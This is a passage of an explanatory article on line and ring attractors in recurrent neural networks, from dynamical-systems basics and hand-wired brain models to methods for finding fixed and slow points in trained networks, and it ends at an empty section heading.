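# Line and Ring Attractors in Trained Neural Networks

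## What line and ring attractors are

A line attractor is a continuous line of resting states in a recurrent neural network (RNN), a network whose activity depends on its previous activity as well as its input. A ring attractor is such a line closed into a loop. Both let a network store a quantity that varies smoothly, such as the direction an animal faces or the evidence it has gathered for one choice over another, with each resting state representing one value. Input moves the network from state to state, and the network stays in its current state when the input stops.

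Neuroscientists wired networks with line and ring attractors by hand in the 1990s to explain how brains hold a gaze or keep a sense of direction. Researchers have since reported the same attractors in networks that learned a task from examples. Judging those reports requires some vocabulary from dynamical systems theory, and an example small enough to check on paper helps.

### The network as a dynamical system

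A dynamical system is a set of variables together with the rules by which they change. In a recurrent network the variables are the activities of the units. The list of all the activities at one moment is the network's state, and the set of all possible states is its state space, which has as many dimensions as the network has units. As the activity changes, the state traces a path through this space. A standard equation for the motion is

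τ dx/dt = −x + J r(x) + B u

Here x is the state, and the function r turns each unit's activity into a firing rate, usually levelling off for large values. The matrix J holds the recurrent weights, where J_ij is the strength of the connection from unit j to unit i. The vector u is the input, and the matrix B sets how strongly each input reaches each unit. The constant τ is the time over which a lone unit's activity decays. *Neural Integrators*, an MIT lecture by Fee (2018), gives about 10 to 100 milliseconds for an isolated neuron. Many papers measure time in units of τ, so the equation becomes dx/dt = −x + J r(x) + B u.

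The term −x is a leak. With nothing else on the right-hand side, a unit's activity would fall to 37 per cent of its value after one τ and to 14 per cent after two. Any longer memory has to come from J r(x), the feedback among the units. In *Attractor and integrator networks in the brain*, a review of theory and recordings, Khona and Fiete (2022) ask how "simple and forgetful units" can together produce activity that lasts far longer than any one of them could alone. Their general answer is positive feedback strong enough to offset the leak.

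A fixed point is a state at which the right-hand side of the network's equation is zero under constant input, so the network stays there. It is stable if the state returns after a small push in any direction, and a saddle point if the state returns after pushes in some directions and moves away after pushes in others. An attractor, as Khona and Fiete define it, is a minimal set of states to which all nearby states eventually flow. The simplest kind is a single stable fixed point. A continuous attractor is a connected continuum of fixed points that attracts nearby states. The attraction matters because a network in which every state was a fixed point would preserve errors along with everything else. Khona and Fiete remark that such a network could add up its inputs but would not be robust to noise.

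To see what happens near a fixed point x*, one replaces the curved dynamics with the linear system that fits them best there. This step is linearization. Write δx for a small displacement from x*. Then

d(δx)/dt = A δx

where A, the Jacobian, is the matrix of partial derivatives of dx/dt with respect to each unit's activity, evaluated at x*. For the network equation above, A = (−I + J R′)/τ, where I is the identity matrix and R′ is a diagonal matrix of the slopes of r at x*. A displacement along an eigenvector of A keeps its direction and changes only in size: after a time t it is e^(μt) times what it was, where μ is the eigenvalue that belongs to that eigenvector. If μ is negative the displacement dies away, and if μ is positive it grows. Complex eigenvalues come in pairs and make the state spiral, inward or outward according to the sign of their real part.

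An eigenvalue near zero indicates memory, because a push along its eigenvector barely decays or grows, so the state stays about where the push left it. At every point of a line attractor, one eigenvalue is zero and its eigenvector points along the line. All the other eigenvalues have negative real parts, so states that stray from the line return to it. Chen, Hua and colleagues (2026) state the same condition for the continuous attractors of navigation models in *Continuous attractor dynamics in spatial navigation*.

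The condition has to hold all along the line, though, because a linearization describes the dynamics only near one point. The system dx/dt = −x³ has an eigenvalue of zero at x = 0, yet every state drifts back to 0. *Computation Through Neural Population Dynamics* (Vyas, Golub and colleagues, 2020) gives a related example, the Duffing oscillator, a nonlinear system with three fixed points. Linear systems approximate its flow well near each fixed point and badly elsewhere.

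### How long the memory lasts

Suppose that r(x) = x, which makes the network linear. An eigenvector of the weight matrix J with eigenvalue λ is then also an eigenvector of the Jacobian, with eigenvalue μ = (λ − 1)/τ. Let c be the component of the state along it. The equation for c is

τ dc/dt = −(1 − λ) c + input

so c decays with the time constant τ/(1 − λ), a formula that Kleinfeld (2022), in *Linear recurrent networks*, derives for a network of any size. With λ = 0 the feedback contributes nothing and the memory lasts for τ. With λ = 0.9 it lasts ten times as long. At λ = 1 the feedback cancels the leak exactly, the decay term vanishes, and c becomes the integral of its input over time, divided by τ. Above 1 the feedback outruns the leak and c grows without limit. The same fact therefore turns up in the literature under two numbers, an eigenvalue near 1 for the weights and an eigenvalue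 near 0 for the Jacobian.

Most networks that run on computers advance in discrete steps, x(t+1) = F(x(t), u(t)). Each step multiplies a displacement along an eigenvector of F's Jacobian by the eigenvalue λ, so n steps multiply it by λⁿ. The displacement falls to 1/e, or 37 per cent, after 1/|ln|λ|| steps, which is about 9.5 steps for λ = 0.9 and 99.5 for λ = 0.99. A lasting memory therefore needs λ close to 1. An eigenvalue of zero means that the displacement disappears in a single step, whereas in continuous time it means that the displacement persists.

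### An integrator with two units

Take two linear units, each of which sends a connection of weight 0.5 to itself and another of weight 0.5 to its partner. All four entries of J are then 0.5. Multiplying J by (1, 1) gives (1, 1) back, and multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (0, 0), so J has eigenvalue 1 along (1, 1) and eigenvalue 0 along (1, −1). With an input u₁ to the first unit and u₂ to the second, the network equation splits into one equation for the sum of the activities and one for their difference:

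τ d(x₁ + x₂)/dt = u₁ + u₂

τ d(x₁ − x₂)/dt = −(x₁ − x₂) + (u₁ − u₂)

Without input, the sum x₁ + x₂ stays constant and the difference x₁ − x₂ decays to zero with time constant τ. Every state with x₁ = x₂ is a fixed point, and every other state converges to that diagonal, so the diagonal is a line attractor.

With τ = 100 ms and the network starting at (0, 0), an input of 1 to both units for 100 ms moves the state to (1, 1), where it stays. A second pulse moves it to (2, 2), and a pulse of −1 then returns it to (1, 1). If the network starts again at (0, 0) and only the first unit receives the pulse, the state is near (0.82, 0.18) when the pulse ends. The difference between the units then fades, and within half a second the state settles at (0.5, 0.5), so the second unit holds half of the memory even though it received no external input.

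Other wirings also produce a line. Fee's lecture uses two units that excite each other with weight 1 but do not excite themselves. The eigenvalues are 1 along (1, 1) and −1 along (1, −1), so the line is the same, but the difference between the units fades twice as fast. Kleinfeld combines self-excitation with mutual inhibition, which makes the line run along (1, −1). This network adds up the difference between its two inputs, which is useful for weighing evidence for "left" against evidence for "right".

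Lowering the four weights from 0.5 to 0.495 reduces the eigenvalue along (1, 1) from 1 to 0.99, so the time constant becomes 100 ms divided by 0.01, or 10 seconds. A simulation of the same network in 10 ms steps has a discrete eigenvalue of 0.999 and forgets over about 1,000 steps, which is also 10 seconds. Strictly speaking, the network no longer has a line attractor, because its only fixed point is (0, 0) and every stored value slowly decays towards it. The network still holds 90 per cent of the stored value after one second but only 5 per cent after 30 seconds, so it looks very like a line attractor in one-second trials and like a network with a single resting state over a minute. The leaky version is usually called an approximate continuous attractor, meaning an attracting set of states along which drift is slow compared with the task, but not zero.

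The standard objection to line attractors as a theory of the brain is the precision they require. Kleinfeld shows that a single self-exciting cell needs feedback of 0.99 to stretch a time constant of 100 ms to 10 seconds, and that feedback of 1.01 makes the system unstable. Fee puts the time constant of the circuit that holds the eyes still at about 30 seconds, which requires feedback accurate to about 0.3 per cent. Fee also shows a more realistic model with spiking neurons, in which cutting the weights by 10 per cent made the integrator leaky and increasing them by 10 per cent made it unstable.

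Even a perfectly tuned line attractor cannot hold a value forever if its units are noisy. Noise pushes the state in random directions. The network corrects pushes off the line but not pushes along it, because the state can rest equally well at any point on the line. *Fixational drift is driven by diffusive dynamics in central neural circuitry* (2022), a study of the small eye movements that occur during attempts to hold the gaze still, describes the result as diffusion, in which errors accumulate and their variance grows in proportion to elapsed time.

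### Lines, rings, planes and tori

A line suits a single quantity that runs from low to high without wrapping around, such as eye position or accumulated evidence. A ring suits heading because it keeps 359 degrees next to 1 degree. On a line, those two headings would be at opposite ends, and the state would have to jump the whole length when the animal turned through north. A plane can hold two independent quantities at once, such as the horizontal and vertical coordinates of a remembered point.

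A torus, the surface of a doughnut, suits two quantities that both repeat. The main example is position as represented by grid cells, neurons in the brain's entorhinal cortex that each fire at many places in a room, arranged in a regular hexagonal pattern. Each time the animal crosses one period of the pattern, in either of two directions, the activity of the whole population returns to its starting state. A fixed number of cells can therefore cover a large space. Chen and colleagues cite recordings in which grid-cell activity occupies a torus in state space.

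A line and a ring attractor each have one near-zero eigenvalue at every point, and a plane and a torus each have two. Linearization at one point therefore gives the attractor's dimension but not its shape. Distinguishing a ring from a line requires following the fixed points to see whether they form a closed loop.

Unlike a line attractor, a ring attractor needs nonlinear units. In a linear network with no input, the sum of two fixed points is also a fixed point, so the fixed points can only form a point, a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional flat space. The usual construction, described by Khona and Fiete, arranges the units in an imaginary circle, where each unit excites its near neighbours and inhibits units farther away. Activity then gathers into a single bump. If the weights follow the same pattern at every position on the circle, the bump can rest anywhere, and its possible resting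 places form the ring. The feedback no longer has to cancel the leak exactly, but the weights must keep this symmetry. If the symmetry is disrupted badly enough, the ring breaks up into separate resting states.

Zhao and Park (2016), in *Interpretable Nonlinear Dynamic Modeling of Neural Trajectories*, write the finished ring in two variables, the overall activity r of the bump (a number here, unlike the function r above) and the heading θ:

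τᵣ dr/dt = r₀ − r

τ_θ dθ/dt = I(t)

The first equation returns the activity to its normal level r₀ after any disturbance. The second changes the heading at a rate proportional to the input I, which would be the animal's turning speed, and keeps it fixed when the input is zero. The Jacobian has one negative eigenvalue and one zero eigenvalue, as expected for a ring attractor.

### Networks wired by hand

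People can hold their eyes still in the dark for about 20 seconds, Kleinfeld notes, although single cells retain an input for only a small fraction of that time. A burst of firing that codes for velocity commands a quick eye movement. To keep the eyes at the new position, the brain has to integrate this velocity and store the result. David Robinson proposed that a linear network does this. In *How the brain keeps the eyes still*, Seung (1996) later reinterpreted existing data on the neural integrator, the circuit in the brainstem and cerebellum responsible for this task. In this account, the circuit's persistent patterns of activity form an attracting line of fixed points, and learning tunes the positive feedback precisely enough to keep the line in place.

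Some later experiments fit this well. Fee describes one in which a local anaesthetic weakened the feedback in the circuit and made the integrator leaky. In another, the experimenters measured the eye position of goldfish and showed them the image motion they would see if their integrator were leaky or unstable. This training could make the integrator itself leaky or unstable. Some process in the fish evidently keeps adjusting the circuit's feedback, which answers part of the objection about precision.

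Models of the sense of direction date from the same years. Head-direction cells, which James Ranck discovered in rats in 1984, fire at a high rate only when the head points in one direction. Their preferred directions persist for some time in the dark, though they gradually drift. When something shifts one cell's preferred direction, the others shift by the same amount, as expected if the cells all belong to one ring. Skaggs, Knierim and colleagues explained this in *A Model of the Neural Basis of the Rat's Sense of Direction* with a circle of cells wired as above, so that one cluster of active cells is the only stable pattern. Two other sets of cells, called rotation cells, move the cluster. A right-rotation cell fires only if it receives input both from the head-direction cell at its own place on the circle and from the balance organs signaling a turn to the right, and it excites the head-direction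 cells just to its right. The cluster shifts that way, activates the next rotation cells, and keeps moving until the turn ends, faster if the turn is faster. Connections from cells that respond to landmarks, strengthened by experience, correct the errors that build up.

Skaggs and colleagues inferred the network's behaviour from its wiring and reported no simulation. They noted that small departures from symmetry would do little harm, but large ones would make the cluster tend to settle at a few points on the circle. In Kechen Zhang's 1996 theory of the same cells, a turning signal instead moves the bump by altering the connections. Redish, Elga and Touretzky (1996), in *A coupled attractor model of the rodent head direction system*, built a model that accurately followed a series of real head rotations and matched the tuning curves of cells from the rats that had made them.

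### Networks that learn their own wiring

In all of these models, the modeler built in the line or ring. In a trained network, an algorithm instead adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the network's error on examples. The resulting network performs the task, but nobody chose its weights, so researchers have to discover its mechanism afterward.

Seung gave an early example in *Learning Continuous Attractors in Recurrent Networks*. The network had a visible layer and a hidden layer, each of 16 by 16 units. It was trained on images of one class of handwritten digit, such as twos, with a randomly placed square patch blanked out, and it learned to fill in the patch over two passes through its feedback loop. Seung then linearized the trained network and found many eigenvalues close to one, which he took as evidence of an approximate continuous attractor, a surface of possible twos. He warned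 that "continuous attractor" is an idealization, because the state of a real network relaxes quickly to some surface and then drifts slowly along it, and the exact location of any true fixed points doesn't matter. He also noted that a linear network trained only to retain its input can succeed by copying it unchanged, which makes every state a fixed point and every eigenvalue one, even though the network has learned nothing about twos.

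Vyas and colleagues distinguish two kinds of trained network. A task-trained network learns to produce correct outputs from a task's inputs, without using neural recordings. A data-constrained network learns to reproduce recorded neural activity. In both cases, researchers then look for states where the network's activity stays constant or nearly constant, and they often find that these states lie along a line or ring.

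Whether a network is judged to have a line or ring attractor can depend on the time scale, as the network with weights of 0.495 shows. It can also depend on the method, as a test by Zhao and Park shows. They simulated the two-variable ring above, whose fixed points form a perfect continuum, and fitted a flexible model to 150 of its trajectories. The fitted model stayed on the circle when they ran it, but its fixed points were separate dots around the circle, most of them stable and the rest unstable. The fit had introduced the gaps between the dots.

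A trained network can contain a line attractor without relying on it. Its output may ignore the slow direction, or its state may never visit the slow points during the task. Intervening on the state tests whether the network uses the line. If the line stores the evidence, pushing the state along it should change the later output as extra evidence would, and pushing the state off it should have little lasting effect. An account of a network is faithful if it names the mechanism the network actually uses, and a faithful account predicts the results of such interventions.

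A network trained only on a task uses no neural recordings, so a ring in the network is at most a hypothesis about the animal. Khona and Fiete look for three signs of an attractor in real circuits: activity stays within a small subset of the possible states, returns to that subset after a disturbance, and persists there for a long time without input that favours one state over another. They consider the question settled for several brain systems. But even the oldest example, the eye-position circuit, is open to argument. *Optogenetic perturbations reveal the dynamics of an oculomotor integrator* (2014) discusses a model in which the circuit's activity drifts systematically towards the state for a central gaze. In that model, the circuit has a single fixed point and returns to it slowly, like the two-unit network with its weights set slightly too low.

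## Finding the slow points of a trained network

Running a trained network until its state settles finds a stable fixed point, and running its equations backwards in time finds a point that repels in every direction. Neither method finds a saddle point, because a state placed near one moves away along some direction whether time runs forwards or backwards. A run of ordinary length also can't distinguish a state at rest from one that is moving very slowly. Sussillo and Barak (2013), in *Opening the Black Box*, replaced these runs with a search that finds all of these kinds of points. Many later reports of attractors in trained networks rely on their search or a variant of it.

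### The search

Hold the input constant and write the network's equation as dx/dt = F(x), so that F(x) is the velocity of the state at x. (For a network that advances in steps, F(x) here means the change in the state over one step.) The search works on the function

q(x) = ½ |F(x)|²

where |F(x)|, the length of the velocity vector, is the speed. The formula is that of the kinetic energy of an object with unit mass. It gives one number for each state, which is zero at the fixed points and positive everywhere else. Finding fixed points then becomes a matter of minimizing q, and a saddle point of the network is as much a minimum of q as an attractor is.

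A system with two variables illustrates this:

dx₁/dt = (1 − x₁²) x₂

dx₂/dt = x₁/2 − x₂

The system has attractors at (1, ½) and (−1, −½) and a saddle point at (0, 0), where the eigenvalues of the Jacobian are about 0.37 and −1.37. Simulated trajectories may pass close to the saddle point but end at one of the attractors. When Sussillo and Barak minimized q from several states along these trajectories, two of the runs ended at the saddle point.

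For a full network the procedure has four steps.

1. Run the trained network on its task and record the states it passes through.
2. Choose many of these states at random and minimize q starting from each one. The gradient of q is AᵀF, where A is the Jacobian, so the minimizer needs only F and A.
3. Sort the results by the value of q. A result is a fixed point if q has fallen to the numerical tolerance of the minimizer. It is a ghost if the minimizer has stopped at a local minimum where q is clearly above zero. To collect slow points, set a cut-off for q and stop each descent as soon as q falls below it.
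4. Linearize the network at each point and examine the eigenvalues.

At a ghost, the gradient AᵀF is zero but F is not. This is possible only if the Jacobian A has a zero eigenvalue, as it does along a line attractor.

### Where the linear approximation holds

The fourth step linearizes the network at points where the state is still moving, and this needs some justification. Near any state x*,

F(x* + δx) = F(x*) + A δx + ½ F″(δx, δx) + …

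where F″ stands for the second derivatives. The linear term A δx describes the motion well if it outweighs the terms on either side of it:

|A δx| > |F(x*)|

|A δx| > |½ F″(δx, δx)|

The linear term dominates only when the displacement from x* is large enough for that term to exceed the leftover velocity F(x*) and small enough for it to exceed the second-order term in F″. At a fixed point F(x*) is zero, so only the upper limit on displacement applies.

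Suppose a system with one variable has velocity 0.01 − δ + 0.5δ² at displacement δ. The linear term is larger than each of the other two for displacements between 0.01 and 2, so the linear approximation holds in that range. If the slope is −0.01 instead of −1, the linear term exceeds the constant term only above 1 and the quadratic term only below 0.02, so the approximation holds at no displacement. Slopes this weak occur along a line attractor, where an eigenvalue is close to zero. The inequalities therefore support the linear approximation in the directions from which the network pulls its state back, but give it little support along the line itself.

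At a slow point x_s, Sussillo and Barak keep the leftover velocity in the linearized equation,

d(δx)/dt = A δx + F(x_s)

where it acts like a weak, constant input. They found it negligible in practice.

### Ghosts

Another system with two variables shows how a network can linger where it has no fixed point:

dx₁/dt = x₂ − (x₁² + ¼ + a)

dx₂/dt = x₁ − x₂

If a is negative, there are two fixed points, at x₁ = x₂ = ½ ± √(−a). They merge when a reaches zero and vanish when a is positive. The function q still has a local minimum, the ghost, at (½, ½ + a/2), where the fixed points used to be. The Jacobian there has eigenvalues of 0 along (1, 1) and −2 along (1, −1). (Sussillo and Barak print −√2 for the second, but the matrix they give yields −2.) States from a wide area are pulled into one narrow path and move slowly along it.

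With a = 0.01, the speed at the ghost is about 0.007, and a state takes roughly 2π/√a, or 63 units of time, to get past. The state would therefore appear to be at rest if observed for only 5 units, while an observation of 1,000 units would show it arriving, slowing down and leaving.

### A sheet of slow points

The main example of slow points is a network of 100 units that learned to average the last two numbers it had received. Each number arrived as a one-second pulse with a height between −1 and 1, and the next pulse followed 5 to 30 seconds later. Just before that next pulse, the output had to equal the average of the last two heights. The network therefore had to store two continuous quantities. A designer would give it a plane attractor, but Sussillo and Barak left the solution to training, which reduced the mean squared error to about 1e-7.

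They then ran the search 200 times at each cut-off for q, with cut-offs between 1e-19 and 1e-4. The slow points formed a two-dimensional sheet in state space. At every slow point, two eigenvalues were approximately zero, and the other 98 corresponded to directions in which perturbations decayed quickly. Only two points on the sheet were fixed points. One was attracting along both directions of the sheet, and the second was attracting along one direction and repelling along the other. They concede that even these two may be slow points rather than true fixed points, because q is so flat near a plane attractor that a minimizer can stall there. However, q was about 1e-21 at both points, which is too small for the difference to matter.

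Strictly speaking, then, the network has no plane attractor. When the network was started at slow points with q of at most 1e-7 and run for 1,000 seconds, its state drifted slowly along the sheet in a pattern organized by the two fixed points. Whether the sheet counts as a memory depends on how long this drift takes compared with a trial, which lasted about 30 seconds. A value of q is therefore meaningful only once it is converted to a speed, √(2q), and multiplied by the length of a trial to give a distance. The table lists these distances for a state that keeps its initial speed.

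| q | Speed (state units per second) | Drift in 30 seconds | Drift in 1,000 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1e-4 | 0.014 | 0.42 | 14 |
| 1e-7 | 0.00045 | 0.013 | 0.45 |
| 1e-10 | 0.000014 | 0.0004 | 0.014 |

A point with q = 1e-4 is slow compared with the network's response to a pulse, but the sheet is only a few units across, so a state that drifted at that speed for a whole trial would lose much of the information it stored. A point with q = 1e-10 is effectively fixed for this task, and would be for trials thirty times as long.

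Training does not require a network to form exact fixed points rather than very slow points. *Implementing Inductive bias for different navigation tasks through diverse RNN attractors* (2020) points out that a fixed point holds its state for an infinite time, while training uses only finite trials. Sussillo and Barak also note that noise may make a fixed point indistinguishable from a very slow point.

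To test whether the slow points explain the network's behaviour, they replaced the network with a chain of linear systems. They collected 2,000 slow points with q just below 1e-10. At each time step, the substitute found the slow point nearest to the current state and moved according to the linearized dynamics there. The full network processed the one-second pulse, so the test did not cover that stage. The network and its substitute then each ran for 20 seconds from the same state. After a pulse, the network has to store the new number as the latest and shift the previous latest number into the older position. The mean squared difference between network and substitute was 0.0067 for the new number and 0.074 for the older one, which correspond to typical errors of about 0.08 and 0.27 for pulses that range from −1 to 1. The substitute therefore reproduced the storing of the new number well,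 but the shifting of the older one only roughly.

Another test addressed the standard objection to line attractors, that they require precisely tuned weights. It used 50 copies of the network at each noise level, with random noise of standard deviation 1e-7 to 0.1 added to all the recurrent weights. At a standard deviation of 0.006, the output drifted, but the mean squared error stayed below 0.01 on average, although the original error was at least ten thousand times smaller. A new search for slow points found a sheet in about the same place, where movement was still slow. However, every slow point on the sheet had become faster, and one fixed point now lay off it.

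### Separate points

The same search gives a different result when a network has to remember a few discrete facts. Sussillo and Barak trained a network of 1,000 units on a 3-bit flip-flop task. Three inputs carry occasional pulses of +1 or −1, and each of three outputs has to hold the sign of the latest pulse on its own input, so the network must be able to remember eight combinations of signs. Their training algorithm, FORCE, changed only the output weights, but the outputs feed back into the network, so these changes also altered its dynamics.

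Minimizing q from 600 states, taken from runs that covered every one-bit change, produced 26 distinct fixed points. Eight are stable, one for each memory. Two repel along four directions and have no obvious use. The other 16 are saddle points that repel along a single direction, and a state released near one travels to a memory. More than one saddle point can lie between the same two memories, which does not happen in networks designed to store eight patterns.

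The saddle points direct the switching between memories. When the pulse that changes the memory (−1, −1, −1) into (1, −1, −1) was increased in height from 0 to 1 in small steps, the state came ever closer to a saddle point, and beyond a certain height it crossed over to the new memory. This is better evidence of mechanism than a map of the points, because the experiment intervenes on the running network and shows that the saddle point marks the boundary. No equivalent test was run on the moving-average network by pushing its state along the sheet.

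### Starting states, cut-offs and inputs

The list of points that a search returns depends on three choices, one of which is where the descents begin. Because q has many local minima, a search finds only those that lie downhill from its starting states. *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019) follows the usual practice of starting from states that the network visits, so that the results bear on what the network does. The number of starting states varies widely. *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks* (2026) uses 1,000. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) uses six for each rhythm it studies, the average state and five slightly displaced copies. Six neighbouring starts can show that there is a resting state nearby, but they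 could not reveal a ring.

Prior expectations can also influence where the search starts. *The effects of the post-delay epochs on working memory error reduction* studies networks that remember an angle, and starts its search from states at the beginning of the memory period because a plot had shown that these states probably lay near a ring. This finds points along the ring efficiently, but it is a poor way to check for resting states elsewhere.

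The cut-off for q is harder to judge because papers define q differently. *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* divides the squared speed by the number of units, and *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* leaves out the factor ½. In a network of 100 units, a cut-off of 1e-8 allows speeds up to 0.00014 under the original definition and 0.001 under the version that averages over units. The value of q also depends on the time unit. If a simulation advances in steps of a tenth of the time constant, the network's state moves a tenth as far per step as per time constant, so q is a hundred times smaller when measured per step.

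Published cut-offs are hard to compare. *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026) treats points with q below 1e-8 as fixed, and *Single-unit activations confer inductive biases for emergent circuit solutions to cognitive tasks* accepts a squared speed of up to 1e-12. *JEDI* (2026) uses 1e-15 for a memory task and 1e-9 for recordings from motor cortex. A cut-off tied to the network's own behaviour is easier to interpret. *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks* requires a speed orders of magnitude below those of normal operation, and *Structured experience shapes strategy learning and neural dynamics* also keeps points that are slow enough on the timescale of its task.

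A stricter cut-off isn't always better. Sussillo and Barak chose 1e-10 for their linear chain as a compromise, because a lower value would have improved each linearization but left parts of the sheet uncovered. *Implementing Inductive bias for different navigation tasks through diverse RNN attractors* reports the same problem in networks that keep track of position. The paper found the slow states by letting the network relax, then tested how well those states could be used to decode position from new trajectories. Accuracy began to fall after about 25 steps of relaxation, by which time the states had started to collect at a few fixed points that had little to do with the task.

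The search also requires choosing a constant input, because a different input may move a fixed point or eliminate it. For the flip-flop and the moving average, Sussillo and Barak set the input to zero, since the pulses were brief and the memory had to last between them. They also trained a network of 200 units to produce a sine wave at one of 51 frequencies, with a constant input to select the frequency. They kept this input on during the search and found a fixed point in the middle of each oscillation. Although the state circles far from this point, the linearization there had a pair of complex eigenvalues whose imaginary part closely matched the target frequency. None of these points exists with the input off. *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs* therefore holds the input at its value for a particular task period in most of its searches.

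In some networks, the input to the recurrence changes at every step. *Riding the Fixed-Point Curve* (2026) examines one of these, the Continuous Thought Machine, an image classifier that processes each picture over a series of internal ticks. Its recurrence has an attracting fixed point at every tick, but the memory that feeds the recurrence keeps changing, so the fixed point moves and the state follows one tick behind. Freezing the conditions at one tick gives a true fixed point, but the running network never settles there. The largest eigenvalue at these points typically had an absolute value of 0.15, far below the 1 that a lasting memory needs. An untrained copy of the classifier also had attracting fixed points, so their presence is not evidence that the network learned them.

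### The missing guarantee

The usual theoretical support for linearizing at a fixed point is the Hartman–Grobman theorem. Under this theorem, a nonlinear network behaves qualitatively like its linearization close enough to a hyperbolic fixed point. A fixed point is hyperbolic if no eigenvalue of the Jacobian has a real part of zero in a continuous-time network, or an absolute value of one in a discrete-time network.

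Every point of a line attractor has an eigenvalue of zero, so the theorem does not apply to any of them. For example, dx/dt = −x³ and dx/dt = x³ have the same linearization at x = 0, but states drift back to zero in the first system and run away from it in the second. A computed eigenvalue of 0.0001 leaves similar doubt, because nonlinear terms may outweigh the linear one a short distance from the point. Linearization can show that a network pulls its state onto a line or sheet, but other methods, such as the 1,000-second runs of the moving-average network, are needed to show whether the state then stays put, drifts to one end or collects at a few points.

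Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Smith, Linderman and Sussillo (2021), in *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems*, call it a potential theoretical issue that has not seemed to cause major trouble in practice. Marraffa, Krause and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks*, object that researchers choose their speed cut-offs subjectively and that linear approximations are not valid around slow points at all. Much of the dispute depends on the time span considered. Over a few seconds of a network's behaviour, a linear system with a small leftover velocity can be a good approximation, and the chain of 2,000 linear systems gives some idea of how good. But no such approximation establishes where the state eventually ends up, which is what the term "attractor" describes.

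### Later tools

In 2018, Golub and Sussillo packaged the search as FixedPointFinder, a toolbox for the machine-learning library TensorFlow. The project description on ecosyste.ms now lists PyTorch as well. The software made the search a routine step, and *JEDI* uses a modified version of it. The Python library canns has a similar finder, with a default cut-off of 1e-12. Researchers who use these tools don't have to program the search themselves, but they still have to choose the starting states, cut-off and input.

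Katz and Reggia (2016), in *Identifying Fixed Points in Recurrent Neural Networks using Directional Fibers*, search for fixed points without using many random starts. They pick a direction c in state space and consider all the states whose velocity is parallel to c, at any speed and with either sign. These states generally form a curve, called a directional fiber. The fiber contains all the fixed points because zero velocity counts as parallel to every direction. The algorithm takes a small step along the curve, corrects its position by Newton's method, and repeats, recording a fixed point wherever the velocity passes through zero. If the weight matrix is invertible, they can calculate a step size that provably keeps the algorithm following the curve.

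Any list of fixed points may be far from complete. In one network of 64 units, the fiber method found 694 fixed points that a conventional search missed, and the conventional search found 476 that the fiber method missed. The fiber method is also designed to find exact fixed points, so in a network like the one that learned the moving average, it would search for the two fixed points and not for the sheet that holds the memory.

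The fixed points of a network of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero when their activity is negative and the activity itself otherwise, can be computed exactly. Such a network is linear within each region of state space where the same units are active. If one step takes a state z to Mz + h inside a region, the only possible fixed point there is (I − M)⁻¹h, and it is a fixed point of the network only if it lies inside the region (*From Redundancy to Minimality*, 2026). Searching every region is difficult because their number can double with each additional unit. *Inferring stochastic low-rank recurrent neural networks from neural data* (2024) searches fewer regions when the network's feedback acts along only a few directions, since such a network can reach only some of them. In a network with 17 fixed points, this exact method found them all, while an approximate search using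 the same number of matrix inversions usually missed some. The formula fails for an exact line attractor, the case of most interest here, because M has an eigenvalue of 1 and so I − M has no inverse.

A list of points also doesn't show how far a memory's basin of attraction extends. *Detecting Invariant Manifolds in ReLU-Based RNNs* (Eisenmann, Brändle and colleagues, 2025) calculates the borders of these basins. The states that flow into a saddle point form its stable manifold, which can separate the states that end at one attractor from those that end at another. Within the saddle point's own linear region, this manifold is flat and spanned by eigenvectors of the Jacobian. The algorithm samples points on the flat piece, runs them backwards in time into the neighbouring regions, fits the next piece of the manifold through them, and repeats. In a 15-unit network trained to choose between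 two options, the two resting states lay 0.34 and 0.32 from the border, so disturbances of about the same size would overturn either choice. The algorithm requires every state to have exactly one predecessor, which an extra term during training encourages. It breaks down where chaotic dynamics fold the manifold into a fractal, and it can only start from saddle points found by an earlier search.

Smith and colleagues wanted to avoid the separate search and improve on the linear approximations it produces. It is often unclear which fixed point to linearize around, and errors build up until the simulated path diverges, so earlier work had resorted to predicting one step at a time. They train the network together with a linear stand-in. At each step, an auxiliary network takes the stand-in's current state and outputs a point e to linearize around, and the stand-in then takes one step of the linearized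 dynamics at e. Training pushes both the original network and the stand-in to perform the task, their states to agree, and each e to be close to a fixed point. After training, the stand-in can run through a whole trial on its own with a much smaller error than the standard method has for single steps.

Joint training can change the network it is supposed to explain. With ordinary training on a 3-bit memory task, the network developed stable points for the eight memories and saddle points between them, as in the 2013 flip-flop. With joint training, it developed eight marginally stable points, each typically with two or three eigenvalues within 0.025 of 1. An ordinary network that had already learned the task also switched to the marginal solution when joint training started from its weights. But on a task that required adding up evidence, joint training left the arrangement of fixed points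 much as it was. The method is therefore good for obtaining a network that one can understand, but riskier for finding out how an existing network works.

Marraffa and colleagues leave the network unchanged and replace the many linearizations with one nonlinear model. They start at a known fixed point and take the slowest eigenvectors of its Jacobian, whose eigenvalues are clearly separated from the rest. Under certain conditions on the eigenvalues, there is a unique smoothest surface that is tangent to those eigenvectors at the fixed point and that states on it never leave. This surface, called a spectral submanifold, is a kind of slow manifold, a smooth attracting curve or surface along which the state moves much more slowly than it is pulled in from outside. Marraffa and colleagues simulate the network and fit one polynomial to the shape of the surface and another to the motion on it.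 This gives an equation with one or two variables instead of a hundred or more. Its zeros are the fixed points on the surface, and its sign between them shows which way the state drifts, which an eigenvalue near zero does not show. They reduced a 100-unit network trained for context-dependent choice to a single variable.

In their sine-wave network, linearizing at the fixed point inside an oscillation gives a spiral that grows without limit at roughly the right frequency. The reduced nonlinear model, which has two variables, instead contains a closed loop that the state approaches from any starting point. When the input set the target frequency to 1.9 Hz, the loop ran at 1.92 Hz in the reduced model and 1.91 Hz in the full network.

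The reduction needs at least one fixed point whose position is roughly known, and its theory requires that point to be hyperbolic. An exact line attractor has no hyperbolic fixed points, but a trained network usually has a few, like the pair on the moving-average sheet, and minimizing q remains a practical way to find them.

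## Choosing between motion and colour

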